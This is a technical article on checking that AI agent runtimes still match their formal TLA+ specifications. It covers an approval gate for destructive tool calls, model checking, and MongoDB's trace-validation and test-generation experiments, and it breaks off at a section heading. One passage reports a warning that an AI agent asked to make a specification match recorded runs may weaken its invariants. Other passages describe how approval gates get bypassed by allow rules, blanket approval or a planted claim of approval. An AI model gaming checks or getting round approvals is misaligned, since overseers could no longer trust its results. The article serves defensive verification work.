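# Checking that an agent runtime still matches its formal specification

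## What a specification says about a running system

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which let it search files, run shell commands, send e-mail or change records in a company's database. The model itself only produces text. The agent runtime (many authors say "harness") is the ordinary software around the model that reads this text, executes the tool calls in it, enforces permissions and approvals, and keeps the state of the session. A formal specification describes the runtime mathematically, as a state machine, and defines the properties it must satisfy.

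Engineers can check a formal specification far more thoroughly than they can test a program, and those at Amazon Web Services have done so for parts of its cloud since 2011. But these checks don't show whether the deployed code behaves as specified. The approval step for dangerous tool calls is a small example that shows why.

### One tool call, from proposal to execution

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to the company's kit for building agents, gives the example of a customer who asks a support agent to cancel order 123. The model emits a structured request containing the name of a tool, `cancel_order`, and its arguments, in this case the order number. The developer has marked this tool as needing approval, so instead of executing the call, the runtime records an interruption and returns the pending request to the application with a saved copy of the run's state. The application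 asks a person to approve or reject the request, then resumes the same run from the saved state. If the person approved, the runtime calls the tool and passes the result to the model. The application can store the saved state, so the run may resume hours later.

Other runtimes run more checks before anyone sees the request. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, the corresponding kit for its Claude models, a request can pass through six steps: hooks (the developer's own checking code), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and finally `canUseTool`, a callback in which the application can ask a person. An earlier step can decide the request, so many calls never reach the callback. According to Anthropic, the callback can also approve a call with changes, and the tool then runs with arguments that the model did not propose. A useful record of an approval therefore has to include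 the approved arguments. Approval steps of some kind are common, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists 15 production systems that ship one.

Almost everything in this sequence is conventional code. Parsing the request, looking up a rule, saving the state and calling the tool are deterministic operations, and an engineer can write down exactly what each should do. The order of outside events varies (a person answers late, a server restarts), but a specification can allow for every order. However, nobody can write down rules that fix what the model will propose. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the model's proposals from the executed actions for this reason, and notes that one call to the model may lead to no action or to several.

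Most formal work on agents assumes nothing about the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes verification systems that embed the model as a "non-deterministic oracle", a component that may return anything. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) leaves the agent's reasoning unrestricted but requires every tool call to pass through the trusted runtime. If a property holds for every sequence of tool calls the model could propose, it also holds when an attacker has manipulated the model, as long as the model has no other route to the tools.

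It therefore matters whether the model or the runtime applies a safeguard. A prompt instruction to ask before deleting anything relies on the model to follow it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) classes such guidance as "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule". Anthropic's documentation likewise states that the prompt shapes what Claude tries to do but has no effect on what the runtime allows. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of formally verified guardrails, treats each proposed call as untrusted data. If an attacker plants a note in the conversation claiming that the customer has already approved, the system does not count it as an approval.

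### An approval gate in TLA+

TLA+ is a specification language based on set theory and temporal logic, the logic of statements about sequences of states. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed it. The specification below covers only the approval gate. Each call has an identifier, arguments and a status.

```
---------------- MODULE ApprovalGate ----------------
CONSTANTS Ids, Args, Destructive
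VARIABLES status, args, approvals, runs
vars == <<status, args, approvals, runs>>

Init ==
    /\ status = [i \in Ids |-> "new"]
    /\ args = [i \in Ids |-> "none"]
    /\ approvals = {}
    /\ runs = {}

Propose(i, a) ==
    /\ status[i] \in {"new", "proposed"}
    /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![i] = "proposed"]
    /\ args' = [args EXCEPT ![i] = a]
    /\ UNCHANGED <<approvals, runs>>

Approve(i) ==
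    /\ status[i] = "proposed"
    /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![i] = "approved"]
    /\ approvals' = approvals \cup {<<i, args[i]>>}
    /\ UNCHANGED <<args, runs>>

Execute(i) ==
    /\ \/ status[i] = "approved"
       \/ status[i] = "proposed" /\ args[i] \notin Destructive
    /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![i] = "executed"]
    /\ runs' = runs \cup {<<i, args[i]>>}
    /\ UNCHANGED <<args, approvals>>

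Next ==
    \E i \in Ids :
        \/ \E a \in Args : Propose(i, a)
        \/ Approve(i)
        \/ Execute(i)

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

NoUnapprovedRun ==
    \A i \in Ids, a \in Destructive :
        <<i, a>> \in runs => <<i, a>> \in approvals
=====================================================
```

The top and bottom lines name and close the module. `CONSTANTS` declares three sets whose contents the engineer chooses later: the identifiers of calls, the possible arguments, and the arguments that make a call destructive. For brevity, an "argument" here includes the name of the tool, so "cancel order 123" is a single value. `VARIABLES` declares what can change. `status` and `args` hold the current status and arguments of each call. `approvals` pairs call identifiers with the arguments someone approved, and `runs` pairs them with the arguments the runtime executed. A state is one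 assignment of values to these variables. The `vars` line groups the four under one name.

`Init` describes the starting state. The symbol `/\` means "and", and `[i \in Ids |-> "new"]` is the function that gives every identifier the value "new". At the start no call has arguments, and both collections are empty.

The next three definitions are actions, the kinds of atomic step that the specification allows. An action relates the state before a step to the state after it, and a prime marks the later value, so `status'` is the status after the step. The first line of `Propose` is the condition that the call is new or still waiting. The second sets the call's status to "proposed" and uses `EXCEPT` to leave the status of all other calls unchanged. The third stores the arguments, and the fourth keeps the two collections as they were. The model may revise a proposal while the proposal is waiting.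 After an approval, the condition in the first line fails, and no other action changes `args`, so the arguments are then fixed.

`Approve` requires a waiting call, marks it as approved, adds its identifier and current arguments to `approvals` as a pair, and leaves the other variables unchanged. `Execute` has a two-line condition joined by `\/`, which means "or". Either someone has approved the call, or the call is still waiting and its arguments are harmless. The remaining lines mark the call as executed, add the pair of identifier and arguments to `runs`, and keep the other variables unchanged.

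`Next` combines the actions. In every step there is some identifier (`\E` means "there exists") for which one of the three actions happens. The line with `\E a \in Args` is where the language model comes in: any arguments whatever may arrive. `Spec` is the whole specification in one formula. The first state satisfies `Init`, and every step (`[]` means "always") satisfies `Next` or leaves all four variables unchanged. A behaviour is a sequence of states that fits this formula, such as this one for a single call `c1`:

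| Step | status | args | approvals | runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | new | none | empty | empty |
| Propose | proposed | cancel | empty | empty |
| Approve | approved | cancel | (c1, cancel) | empty |
| Execute | executed | cancel | (c1, cancel) | (c1, cancel) |

`NoUnapprovedRun` is the property that matters. It requires every pair of an identifier and destructive arguments in `runs` to be in `approvals` too (`\A` means "for all"). It is meant as an invariant, a property that must hold in every reachable state. It requires approval before the call, even though the formula has no word for "before", because `Execute` adds to `runs` and never to `approvals`. The property can therefore hold right after a destructive call only if the approval was already there. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorizing agents' actions, has a similar theorem. Every protected call must use up a permit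 that a reviewer issued earlier in the same task for that exact operation and those exact arguments. A call that fails still uses up its permit.

The gate has no action for rejection, so a call that the reviewer rejects stays at "proposed". The formula also doesn't require any call to make progress. It specifies safety (what may happen) but not liveness (what must eventually happen).

### Steps that change nothing, and finer descriptions

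Steps that leave `vars` unchanged are called stuttering steps. Allowing them makes it possible to compare descriptions at different levels of detail. Lamport (2018), in *Stuttering Steps*, compares a behaviour to the frames of a video. Filming at a higher frame rate repeats some frames, but the result is still a valid video of the same system. Likewise, a specification of a clock with hours and minutes should accept a clock that also shows seconds, even though the minutes stay the same on most ticks.

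Real runtimes have extra steps of this sort. *LEANGUARD* records a reservation before a tool runs, so that nobody can repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown. A detailed specification of such a runtime would have one step for the reservation and another for the tool's reply. If we consider only the four variables of the approval gate, the reservation can count as `Execute` and the reply as a stuttering step. The detailed specification refines the simpler one if every behaviour of the detailed specification is, in this way, also a behaviour of the simpler one. In logic, this means that the detailed specification implies the simpler one.

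One could in principle continue down to the program itself. In *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) call a formal proof of that whole chain "a daunting task". One difficulty is the grain of atomicity, meaning how much work counts as one indivisible step. Specification writers choose it, but common programming languages give no explicit control over it.

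### What a successful check proves

In model checking, a program explores every reachable state of a state machine. TLC, the model checker used in most of the TLA+ work here, needs a finite instance, so the engineer fills in the constants, say two identifiers and two possible arguments, "read" and "cancel", of which only "cancel" is destructive. Each call can then be in 8 situations, and the two calls together have 64 reachable states. TLC evaluates the invariant in each of them. The engineer has to turn off TLC's deadlock check, since no step remains once both calls have run. Ten identifiers would give 8 to the power of 10 states, about a billion, so engineers keep instances small.

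If a reachable state breaks the invariant, TLC prints a counterexample, a behaviour that leads to that state. Suppose a developer adds an action that lets someone edit the arguments of an approved call without resetting its status. The shortest counterexample has four steps: propose "read", approve it, edit it to "cancel", execute. A reviewer might have spotted that bug. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports a harder case, in which TLC found a bug that could lose data in the replication design of the database service DynamoDB. The shortest path to the bug had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it.

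If the check of the gate succeeds, no order of proposals, approvals and executions, with any choice of arguments, can lead to an unapproved cancellation in an instance of that size. Engineers must still judge whether two calls are enough to stand for two thousand, a point Lamport (2025) makes about model checking in general in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*. A proof can remove that doubt. For the gate, the proof needs one further fact, that whenever a call has the status "approved", its current arguments are in `approvals`. `Approve` makes this true, and no other action can make it false. Such facts are hard to find for larger specifications, and *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes AI agents that use TLC's counterexamples to refine candidate facts before a proof checker confirms the result.

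Neither the check nor the proof involves the runtime's code. TLC reads only the specification, so a programmer could delete the approval test from the runtime, run TLC again and get the same success message. When engineers at Amazon learned about TLA+, they usually asked how one knows that the code implements the verified design. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* answers, "we do not know". It reasonably argues that verifying the design is still worthwhile, because coding mistakes are very unlikely to fix a mistake in the design.

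### Four sources of divergence

*What if the spec doesn't match the code?*, an essay on formal methods, describes engineers' worries that they will implement the specification incorrectly and that the code will later drift from it. For an agent runtime, it helps to separate four cases, because different checks catch them.

Code and specification can disagree from the first day. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes an option, `alwaysApprove`, that keeps a tool approved for the rest of a run. If the specification requires approval for each call, code that turns this option on violates it. After a reviewer approves the cancellation of order 123, the agent can cancel order 124 without anyone approving those arguments. The specification itself can also make wrong assumptions about the system's environment. In *Automating Trace Validation with PGo*, Hackett and Beschastnikh tested systems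 whose code a compiler had generated from the specification, which should rule out transcription errors. Of the nine bugs they list, five came from wrong assumptions about the network, timeouts or failure detection.

Code that starts out matching its specification can also change later. Before version 2.1.234 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the command that opens the dialog for changing permission rules waited until the current turn ended. Users can now open the dialog while the agent is working, and according to Anthropic, a changed rule applies from the next tool call in the same turn. A specification that treats the rules as fixed during a turn therefore no longer matches the program, though the new behaviour may be better. Waiting approvals make this worse, because a person may approve a call under one version of the code and the runtime may execute it under the next. OpenAI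 recommends that developers store a version number with the saved state and install two versions of the kit side by side.

A running system can stop matching its specification while its code stays the same, because its configuration or environment can change. For example, an application may ask a person for approval in the `canUseTool` callback. If an operator then adds the cancellation tool to the list of allowed tools, the runtime approves calls to that tool before it reaches the callback, and the checks there are "silently bypassed", in the words of Anthropic's documentation. The TypeScript version of the kit prints a warning for the most obvious settings of this kind, but not for allow rules that come from settings files. Every specification also assumes something about the system's environment. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), which checks an agent's calls against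 rules about their order and the state of the tools, assumes that no other process modifies that state. This assumption fails if a second service starts writing to the same database.

In the last case, somebody has altered the specification to fit the runtime. A check reports a mismatch, and instead of repairing the runtime, an engineer removes "cancel" from `Destructive`. Code and specification agree again and TLC succeeds, but customers' orders can now be cancelled without approval. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI agent with the goal of making a specification match recorded runs may likewise weaken the invariants or distort the model until it does. Removing "cancel" can be legitimate if the company has decided that cancellations no longer need approval. The edited text looks the same either way, so a reviewer has to know what the requirement was.

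Specification drift is the general name for divergence that arises when code, configuration or specification changes and the others do not follow.

### Terms for the checks

Conformance checking is any test of whether code and specification agree. Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020), in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, give three reasons for it from their work at the database company MongoDB. It can catch transcription errors, prevent bugs while a large organization rapidly develops the code, and keep several implementations of one specification consistent with each other.

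Trace validation, one form of conformance checking, starts from the running system. Engineers add code that records what the system does (instrumentation), collect the log of one execution (a trace), and check whether the specification allows a behaviour that matches it. Test-case generation starts from the specification and turns its behaviours into tests that the code must pass. *AgentRFC* (2026), which applies TLA+ to AI agent protocols, does this by extracting counterexamples from the model checker TLC and replaying each one against a live implementation.

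Runtime verification checks an execution, live or from its log, against a formally stated property. It can check less than trace validation does. Suppose the runtime executes the same approved cancellation twice. A monitor for `NoUnapprovedRun` raises no alarm, because the approval exists. If the log names the action at each step, trace validation would reject it, because the specification never allows `Execute` for a call that has already run. Both methods cover only recorded executions, and Cirstea and colleagues state that trace validation gives no formal guarantee of correctness.

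A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A developer could cite TLC's result for the approval gate in a safety case as evidence that the agent cannot cancel an order without approval. The safety case would then also need evidence that the deployed runtime, as configured, still conforms to the gate's specification.

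## MongoDB's two experiments of 2020

In 2020, Jesse Davis, Max Hirschhorn and Judah Schvimer tried two kinds of conformance checking on two MongoDB products. They checked traces of the database server against an existing specification and gave up after ten weeks of work. For a mobile product, they successfully generated tests from a new specification. This took one engineer four weeks.

### Two directions of conformance

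The retrospective *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) explains the two methods with two sets. `B_spec` is the set of behaviours that the specification allows, and `B_code` is the set of the real program's behaviours, described in the specification's variables.

The first direction is `B_code ⊆ B_spec`, which means the specification allows everything the code does. If this holds, the code refines the specification, and any invariant of the specification also holds for the code. Trace validation tests this direction. One trace outside `B_spec` refutes the inclusion, but matching traces don't prove it.

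The second direction is `B_spec ⊆ B_code`, which means that the code can follow every behaviour of the specification. Test-case generation tests this one.

For the approval gate, a runtime that executes an approved cancellation twice violates the first inclusion. A runtime that refuses every cancellation, even an approved one, satisfies the first inclusion but violates the second, because it can't follow the behaviour in which an approved cancellation runs.

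Only the first inclusion matters for safety properties. Generated tests can still provide evidence for it if the code is deterministic. Such code has only one possible result for given inputs, so a test that gets the specified result rules out any other for those inputs.

### Checking traces of the database server

A MongoDB database usually runs on three servers, or nodes. The nodes elect a leader, which receives all writes and appends them to its log, and the other nodes (followers) copy the log. A write is committed once a majority of nodes have it, and the newest committed write is the commit point. The engineers chose `RaftMongo.tla`, a 345-line specification of how nodes learn the commit point. For each node, it tracks the node's role (leader or follower), the newest election term it has recorded, its commit point and its log. TLC had checked that no committed write is ever lost and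 that all nodes eventually learn the commit point.

Davis and colleagues wanted to collect traces from all 423 handwritten integration tests and 23 randomized test suites and check them against all of the server's specifications. They first added a procedure to the C++ code that logs a node's four variables whenever the node takes a step corresponding to an action in `RaftMongo.tla`. All three nodes ran on one machine and shared its clock. Before logging, a node waited until the clock's millisecond digit changed, which gave the entries a strict order.

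A Python script then merged the three logs by timestamp. Each entry described only one node, so the script had to reconstruct the state of all three. It started from a known initial state and updated it entry by entry. If node 2 logged that it had become leader in term 2, for example, the script changed the state like this:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | leader, term 1 | follower, term 1 | follower, term 1 |
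| after | follower, term 1 | leader, term 2 | follower, term 1 |

The script marks node 1 as becoming a follower here, although the node has logged nothing, because `RaftMongo.tla` allows at most one leader at a time.

The script wrote the sequence of states into a new TLA+ module, `Trace.tla`, which adds a counter variable. Each step increases the counter and loads the next recorded state. TLC then checked whether the recorded behaviour was also a behaviour of `RaftMongo.tla`.

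With tracing turned on, 120 of the 423 handwritten tests failed, which leaves the roughly 300 that Davis mentions in 2025. The engineers checked traces from only five of these and from one randomized test, the "rollback fuzzer", which breaks and restores network connections while it runs random database operations. Davis writes that the traces never matched the specification, but according to the 2020 paper, one of the five handwritten tests passed and the other four violated the specification.

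### Why the trace experiment failed

Logging the four variables consistently was the hardest part and took about a month. The server runs many threads and uses locks to keep them from interfering with each other. The new code had to log each change after it happened but before another node could see it. Otherwise a follower could log that it had copied an entry before the leader logged that entry. The code therefore had to hold locks while logging, and threads must acquire locks in a fixed order or they may deadlock, blocking each other forever. If the order is A, B, C, the procedure that makes a node the leader might hold A and C when the new code needs B to read the node's log. Acquiring B would risk a deadlock, but releasing C first could reveal the new role before it was logged.

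The engineers eventually got around this by having the storage engine return a slightly old copy of the log, which it could do without locking the log. The specification happened to permit an old copy wherever they couldn't get a current one. By then they had used most of their budget, and they worried that they had changed the server too much to test it realistically.

The specification also differed too much from the code. MongoDB's engineers had written it to check a design, long after most of the server was written, and had simplified it for that purpose. When an old leader votes for a new one, the old leader steps down before the new one takes over, but `RaftMongo.tla` treats this as a single step. The real protocol also lets two leaders coexist briefly. The specification originally treated the election term as one number known to all nodes, whereas real nodes learn of a new term at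 different times.

One of the mismatches was a real fault in the server. A newly added node first has to copy the existing data, and until it finishes, its log entries are not durable. The server still counted such nodes towards the majority that commits a write. The engineers already knew about the fault and had deliberately specified the correct behaviour. The fuzzer's trace reproduced the fault after four steps, and the remaining 2,683 steps went unchecked. This suggests that trace validation can find serious bugs, but that a single known bug can prevent it from checking the rest of a trace.

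For each mismatch, the engineers could fix the server, avoid the behaviour in tests, change the specification, or have the Python script alter the trace. They did all of these except fix the server, and each had a drawback. They avoided tests with two leaders, so those situations went unchecked. A new node copies only recent log entries, but in the specification it copies all of them, so the script added the missing entries to the trace. Davis and colleagues worried that a mistake in this part of the script could hide a harmful bug in the server.

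They also added or changed 252 of the specification's 345 lines. This raised the number of reachable states from 42,034 to 371,368 and TLC's running time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. More detail would have added even more states, so a specification that matches the traces may have too many states to check exhaustively.

Finally, little of the work would have carried over to the next specification. The engineers considered `Locking.tla`, which describes how locks work inside one server process. It shares no variables with `RaftMongo.tla`, so they would have needed new tracing code and mostly new log processing. They estimated that each further specification would take nearly as much work as the first, and cancelled the project.

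Cirstea and colleagues have since replied that two techniques would have removed some of these obstacles. One is to log only some of the variables and let TLC infer the missing values, and the other is to combine several actions into one step. Davis and Schvimer knew in 2020 that they could log only some of the variables, but worried that the check would then miss bugs. Neither technique helps when the server does something the specification really forbids, such as having two leaders.

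In the retrospective, Davis still considers trace-checking worthwhile, and points to a Microsoft team that succeeded from a similar start. Davis would now make sure that the specification and code match at the beginning, and resolve each discrepancy right away by changing one or the other. The specification would also describe easily observed events, such as network messages, to avoid taking a snapshot of a multithreaded process. The 2020 paper also suggests tracing one module at a time in a unit test, which the team had not tried. This is less realistic but avoids much of the trouble with locks.

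### Generating tests for a merge algorithm

The second experiment concerned MongoDB Realm Sync, a now-discontinued product that synchronized data between mobile devices and a central server. People could change data while offline, so the software had to merge conflicting changes. It used operational transformation, which rewrites an incoming change to fit the changes already made.

Suppose a list contains 1, 2, 3. One client replaces the third element with 4, while another removes the second element. When the replacement arrives at the second client, that client's list has only two elements, so the algorithm rewrites "replace the third element" as "replace the second element". Both clients end up with 1, 4.

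Clients and server originally shared one C++ implementation of this algorithm. MongoDB was rewriting the server in Go, and the two implementations had to resolve every conflict identically. The software supported 19 operations, six of them on arrays. These six needed 21 merge rules, one for each pair of operations, including each operation paired with itself. These rules were the most complex and took about 1,000 lines of C++.

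Hirschhorn translated the 21 rules by hand from C++ into TLA+, which took two weeks. The main invariant was that either some client still has changes to merge or all clients have the same data. Checking it with TLC exposed several mistakes in the translation. TLC also crashed when one client swapped two elements and another moved an element. The merge rule called itself forever, and Hirschhorn found the same infinite recursion in the C++ code. The bug was a surprise because the product was mature and had been through a lot of randomized testing. The team deprecated the swap operation, and Hirschhorn left it out of the remaining work.

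Satisfying the invariant is weak evidence that the specification describes the C++ code, because rules that always empty the list would also leave all clients with the same data. To test conformance, Hirschhorn had TLC output the complete graph of reachable states for three clients that each perform one operation on a list of three elements. The graph had 30,184 states and 4,913 paths from a first state to a last one. Without swaps, each client has 17 possible operations, since it can replace any of 3 elements, remove any of 3, insert at 4 positions, make 6 different moves or clear the list. Three clients therefore have 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 possible combinations, which matches the number of paths.

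A 755-line program turned each path into a C++ unit test. Each test sets up the list, performs the three operations, merges them, and checks the rewritten operations and the final list against the specification. All 4,913 tests passed. To see how thorough they were, Hirschhorn measured how many of the 86 branches in the merge code (the alternatives at its if-statements) each set of tests reached. The 36 handwritten tests reached 18 (21%). A fuzzer, which runs a program on random inputs, reached 79 (92%) after about 8 million executions, and the generated tests reached all 86.

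Full branch coverage doesn't prove that the code is correct, and these tests found no bugs. TLC had found the infinite recursion earlier, while checking the specification. Conformance tests are poorly suited to finding such a bug, because Hirschhorn had copied it from the code into the specification, so the two agreed. The tests gave good evidence that the specification and the C++ code agree, and MongoDB could then use the same specification to generate tests for the Go server.

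The merge algorithm suited this method because it is a self-contained function with defined inputs and outputs. The result doesn't depend on the order in which clients exchange their changes, so a small set of cases covers all the rules. But in the database server, an election can happen at any time and followers can fall behind unpredictably. Davis and colleagues had considered generating tests for the server too, but they would have had to insert pauses to force it through each behaviour. That would have taken a lot of test code and changed the server so much that the results would be doubtful.

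An agent runtime probably has parts of both kinds. Deciding whether a tool call needs approval, given the call and the current rules, is like applying a merge rule and should suit generated tests. Saving a run, waiting for a person and resuming after a restart are more like what the database server does.

### The storage layer, five years later

MongoDB later used test-case generation on one well-separated component of the database server itself. *Design and Modular Verification of Distributed Transactions in MongoDB* (Schultz and Demirbas, 2025) specifies how the database handles transactions (groups of reads and writes that take effect together) across many servers. Each server stores its data through a component called WiredTiger, which the specification describes in a separate module of about 332 lines. The transactions protocol relies on WiredTiger behaving as this module describes,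 so the researchers tested whether the real component does.

With two keys, two transactions and three timestamps, the module has 490,360 reachable states. A program selected paths that together cover all the states, treating states as the same if they differ only by a symmetry such as swapped names. These paths became 87,143 tests, averaging 15 steps each. Each step calls WiredTiger, and the test compares the returned status and any value read with the specification. All the tests passed. MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) reports that generating and running them took around 40 minutes, which is short enough to repeat often.

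These tests compare only what WiredTiger returns, so they don't need snapshots of its internal state. They don't cover concurrency between clients, where many database bugs arise, but Schultz and Demirbas consider it feasible to extend them to do so.

The code and the specification had disagreed during development, and the researchers resolved this by changing the specification. In one case, a transaction starts reading the data as of timestamp 3, and a second transaction then commits a write with timestamp 2. The first transaction must see this write, although it was already running when the write committed. The early specification didn't allow this, because it gave each transaction a fixed copy of the data at its start.

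Changing a specification to match the code can hide a fault, but here the protocol depended on WiredTiger's actual behaviour. When the researchers removed the added detail from the specification, TLC found a 27-step execution in which the protocol violates its guarantee that transactions read from a consistent snapshot.

### Steering a distributed system along a behaviour

Other researchers have built tools that force whole distributed systems to follow a specified behaviour, which Davis and colleagues had thought impractical for their server. *Model Checking Guided Testing for Distributed Systems* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) presents Mocket, a tool for Java programs. Developers mark the variables and pieces of code that correspond to variables and actions in the TLA+ specification. When a thread reaches a marked action, Mocket blocks it and notifies a central scheduler, which releases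 the thread only when its action is next in the test. After the action, Mocket compares the program's variables with the state in the specification. It can also kill a node, skip the code that handles a message (as if the message were lost) or run that code twice.

Mocket reports a problem if the values differ, if an expected action doesn't arrive in time, or if threads are still waiting to perform other actions when the test ends. Wang and colleagues found seven bugs in three systems, and three of the bugs were previously unknown. Two other mismatches came from mistakes in the official specification of Raft, a widely used protocol for replicating a log. A report doesn't show whether the implementation or the specification is wrong, so a person has to investigate each one.

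SandTable (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) needs no changes to the program under test because it intercepts the program's system calls. This lets it control when messages arrive, timeouts expire and nodes crash. SandTable chooses random behaviours of the specification, replays them in the real system and compares the two after each event. Developers correct the specification until no discrepancy appears for a set period, such as 30 minutes. This stopping rule is practical but doesn't guarantee that no discrepancies remain.

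The specification in SandTable describes what the code does, including its bugs, whereas `RaftMongo.tla` described what the server should do. Once the specification and the code agree, TLC searches the specification for violations of safety properties, and SandTable replays each violation in the real system to confirm it. Searching the specification is much faster than running the system. For one bug, the search took 3.8 minutes, while running the corresponding executions in the real system took 257 hours.

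Tang and colleagues applied SandTable to eight systems and found 23 bugs, 18 of them new. TLC's search revealed 16, and conformance checking revealed another six as a by-product. They estimate that conformance checking took 1 to 15 person-days per system. That is much less than the ten weeks at MongoDB, but these systems were far smaller, and for most of them the researchers had written new specifications that followed the code closely.

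*Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) addresses the problem that adding detail to a specification enlarges its state space. The researchers specified the modules of ZooKeeper, a service that many distributed systems use for coordination, at several levels of detail. They built a tool, Remix, that combines these into one specification with different levels for different modules. An engineer can then describe one module in detail without making the whole specification too large for TLC to check.

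According to Davis, a programmer checks conformance by adding code that maps Java variables to the specification's variables and sets the order in which threads run. The model checker then picks random behaviours, and a test framework checks that the Java code can follow them. The researchers found six deep bugs in ZooKeeper with this approach and verified the fixes.

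## Matching an incomplete log to a specification

MongoDB's engineers spent most of their effort recording every variable of the specification at each step. Cirstea and colleagues built a framework for Java programs that works with an incomplete log. The program logs what is easy to record, and TLC searches for values that fill in the rest. Their running example is two-phase commit, a protocol that makes several databases either all commit a transaction or all abort it.

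### The protocol and its specification

Each database has a resource manager, and one transaction manager coordinates them. A resource manager that has finished its part of the transaction sends a "Prepared" message. Once the transaction manager has received this message from every resource manager, it sends "Commit" to all of them. It can also send "Abort" earlier, for example after a deadline.

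The specification has four variables. `rmState` holds the state of each resource manager and `tmState` that of the transaction manager. `tmPrepared` is the set of resource managers from which the transaction manager has received "Prepared", and `msgs` is the set of all messages that anyone has ever sent. Two of the actions look like this:

```
TMRcvPrepared(r) ==
    /\ [type |-> "Prepared", rm |-> r] \in msgs
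    /\ tmState = "init"
    /\ tmPrepared' = tmPrepared \cup {r}
    /\ UNCHANGED <<msgs, rmState, tmState>>

TMCommit ==
    /\ tmPrepared = RM
    /\ tmState = "init"
    /\ msgs' = msgs \cup {[type |-> "Commit"]}
    /\ tmState' = "done"
    /\ UNCHANGED <<tmPrepared, rmState>>
```

`RM` is the set of all resource managers, so the first line of `TMCommit` allows a commit only after all of them have reported. The action `RMPrepare(r)` changes the state of `r` from "working" to "prepared" and adds a message from `r` to `msgs`. The remaining actions cover aborting and receiving the final order.

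### What the program logs

A Java method makes many small changes, and the programmer has to decide at which moment a step of the specification has happened. Cirstea and colleagues recommend logging when the program changes something that other processes share, such as when it sends or receives a message, acquires or releases a lock, or writes to permanent storage. A resource manager therefore logs `RMPrepare` when it sends its message. The log entry is in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

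```
{"clock": 1, "event": "RMPrepare", "event_args": ["rm-1"],
 "msgs": [{"op": "AddElement", "path": [],
           "args": [{"type": "Prepared", "rm": "rm-1"}]}],
 "rmState": [{"op": "Update", "path": ["rm-1"],
              "args": ["prepared"]}]}
```

The entry records changes to variables rather than their full values. The `msgs` field contains one added message, and `rmState` gives only the new state of `rm-1`. Everything except the timestamp is optional. A programmer may leave out a variable because its value is very large, or because the program handles it only in encrypted form.

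Each process writes its own log, and a script merges the logs by timestamp. Processes on one machine can share a clock kept in a file. Processes on different machines can use a clock server or logical clocks, which order events without measuring time.

The position of the log call within a method matters too. A resource manager logs `RMPrepare` just before it sends the message, so the receipt always has a later timestamp. In the code in *Validating Traces of Distributed Systems Against TLA+ Specifications* (Merz, 2024), the transaction manager logs `TMCommit` only after sending "Commit" to everyone. A fast resource manager could then log its receipt before `TMCommit` is logged, and TLC would reject a correct run. The code in Merz's 2023 talk of the same title avoids this by taking the timestamp before sending the first message.

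### The trace specification

TLC checks the log with a trace specification, which extends the original specification with a line counter, `l`. `Trace` is the merged log, loaded as a sequence of records.

```
IsEvent(e) ==
    /\ l \in 1..Len(Trace)
    /\ "event" \in DOMAIN Trace[l] => Trace[l].event = e
    /\ UpdateVariables(Trace[l])
    /\ l' = l + 1

IsTMCommit == IsEvent("TMCommit") /\ TMCommit
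```

`IsEvent(e)` first requires that an unmatched log line remains. If that line names an event, the name must be `e` (`=>` means "implies", and `DOMAIN` gives the fields of a record). For each of the four variables, `UpdateVariables` then sets the new value if the log line contains a change to that variable, and otherwise leaves it open. The last line of the definition advances the counter.

`IsTMCommit` combines `IsEvent` with the original action, so a step must match both the log line and the specification. Every other action has a similar counterpart. If the log line includes the action's arguments, TLC tries only those. Otherwise, it tries all possible arguments.

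TLC evaluates these formulas from left to right, so it takes new values from the log before it tests the original action, which supplies any values the log omits. Suppose a line contains only the event `TMRcvPrepared` and the argument `rm-1`. TLC already has the current value of `tmPrepared`, and the action defines the new value as that set with `rm-1` added. If the argument is also missing and two resource managers have sent messages, there are two possible next states. TLC keeps both, and a later line may rule one out.

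If an unrecorded variable has infinitely many possible values, TLC cannot instead try every value of the right type and discard those that don't fit. *EWD998ChanTrace.md*, a diary of one experiment with trace validation, reports this problem with a variable that held queues of messages.

### When a log matches

The formal definition of trace validation uses two sets. *S* is the set of finite behaviours that the specification allows. *T* is the set of finite behaviours compatible with the log, in which unrecorded variables may have any values. The log matches the specification if at least one behaviour is in both sets:

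*S* ∩ *T* ≠ ∅

If the log is complete, *T* contains only the recorded behaviour, and the condition means that the specification allows that behaviour. If the log has gaps, *T* contains many behaviours, only one of which is what the program did.

A stricter condition would be *T* ⊆ *S*, which requires the specification to allow every behaviour compatible with the log. This would reject almost every incomplete log, including those of correct runs. If the log omits `tmState`, for example, *T* includes behaviours in which `tmState` changes from "done" back to "init", even if the program never made that change. The specification forbids the change, so *T* is not a subset of *S*.

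A faulty run can meet the weaker condition. If the log is accurate, the program's real behaviour is in *T*. If *S* and *T* don't overlap, that behaviour is outside *S*, so the program doesn't match the specification. If they do overlap, TLC has found an allowed behaviour that fits the log, but the real one may be a different member of *T* that is outside *S*. In the extreme case, a log with only empty entries matches any behaviour of the same length.

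A permissive specification has a similar effect, because it makes *S* larger. In *OmniLink*, Hackett, Wrench and colleagues (2026) consider a precise but wrong model more valuable than a permissive one, because a developer can investigate the failures that the precise model produces. In *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking*, Silaş and Crăciun (2026) avoid gaps by requiring complete logs. They check access rights in Kubernetes, which runs applications on clusters of machines and already records the changes they need in its audit log.

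### A message counted twice

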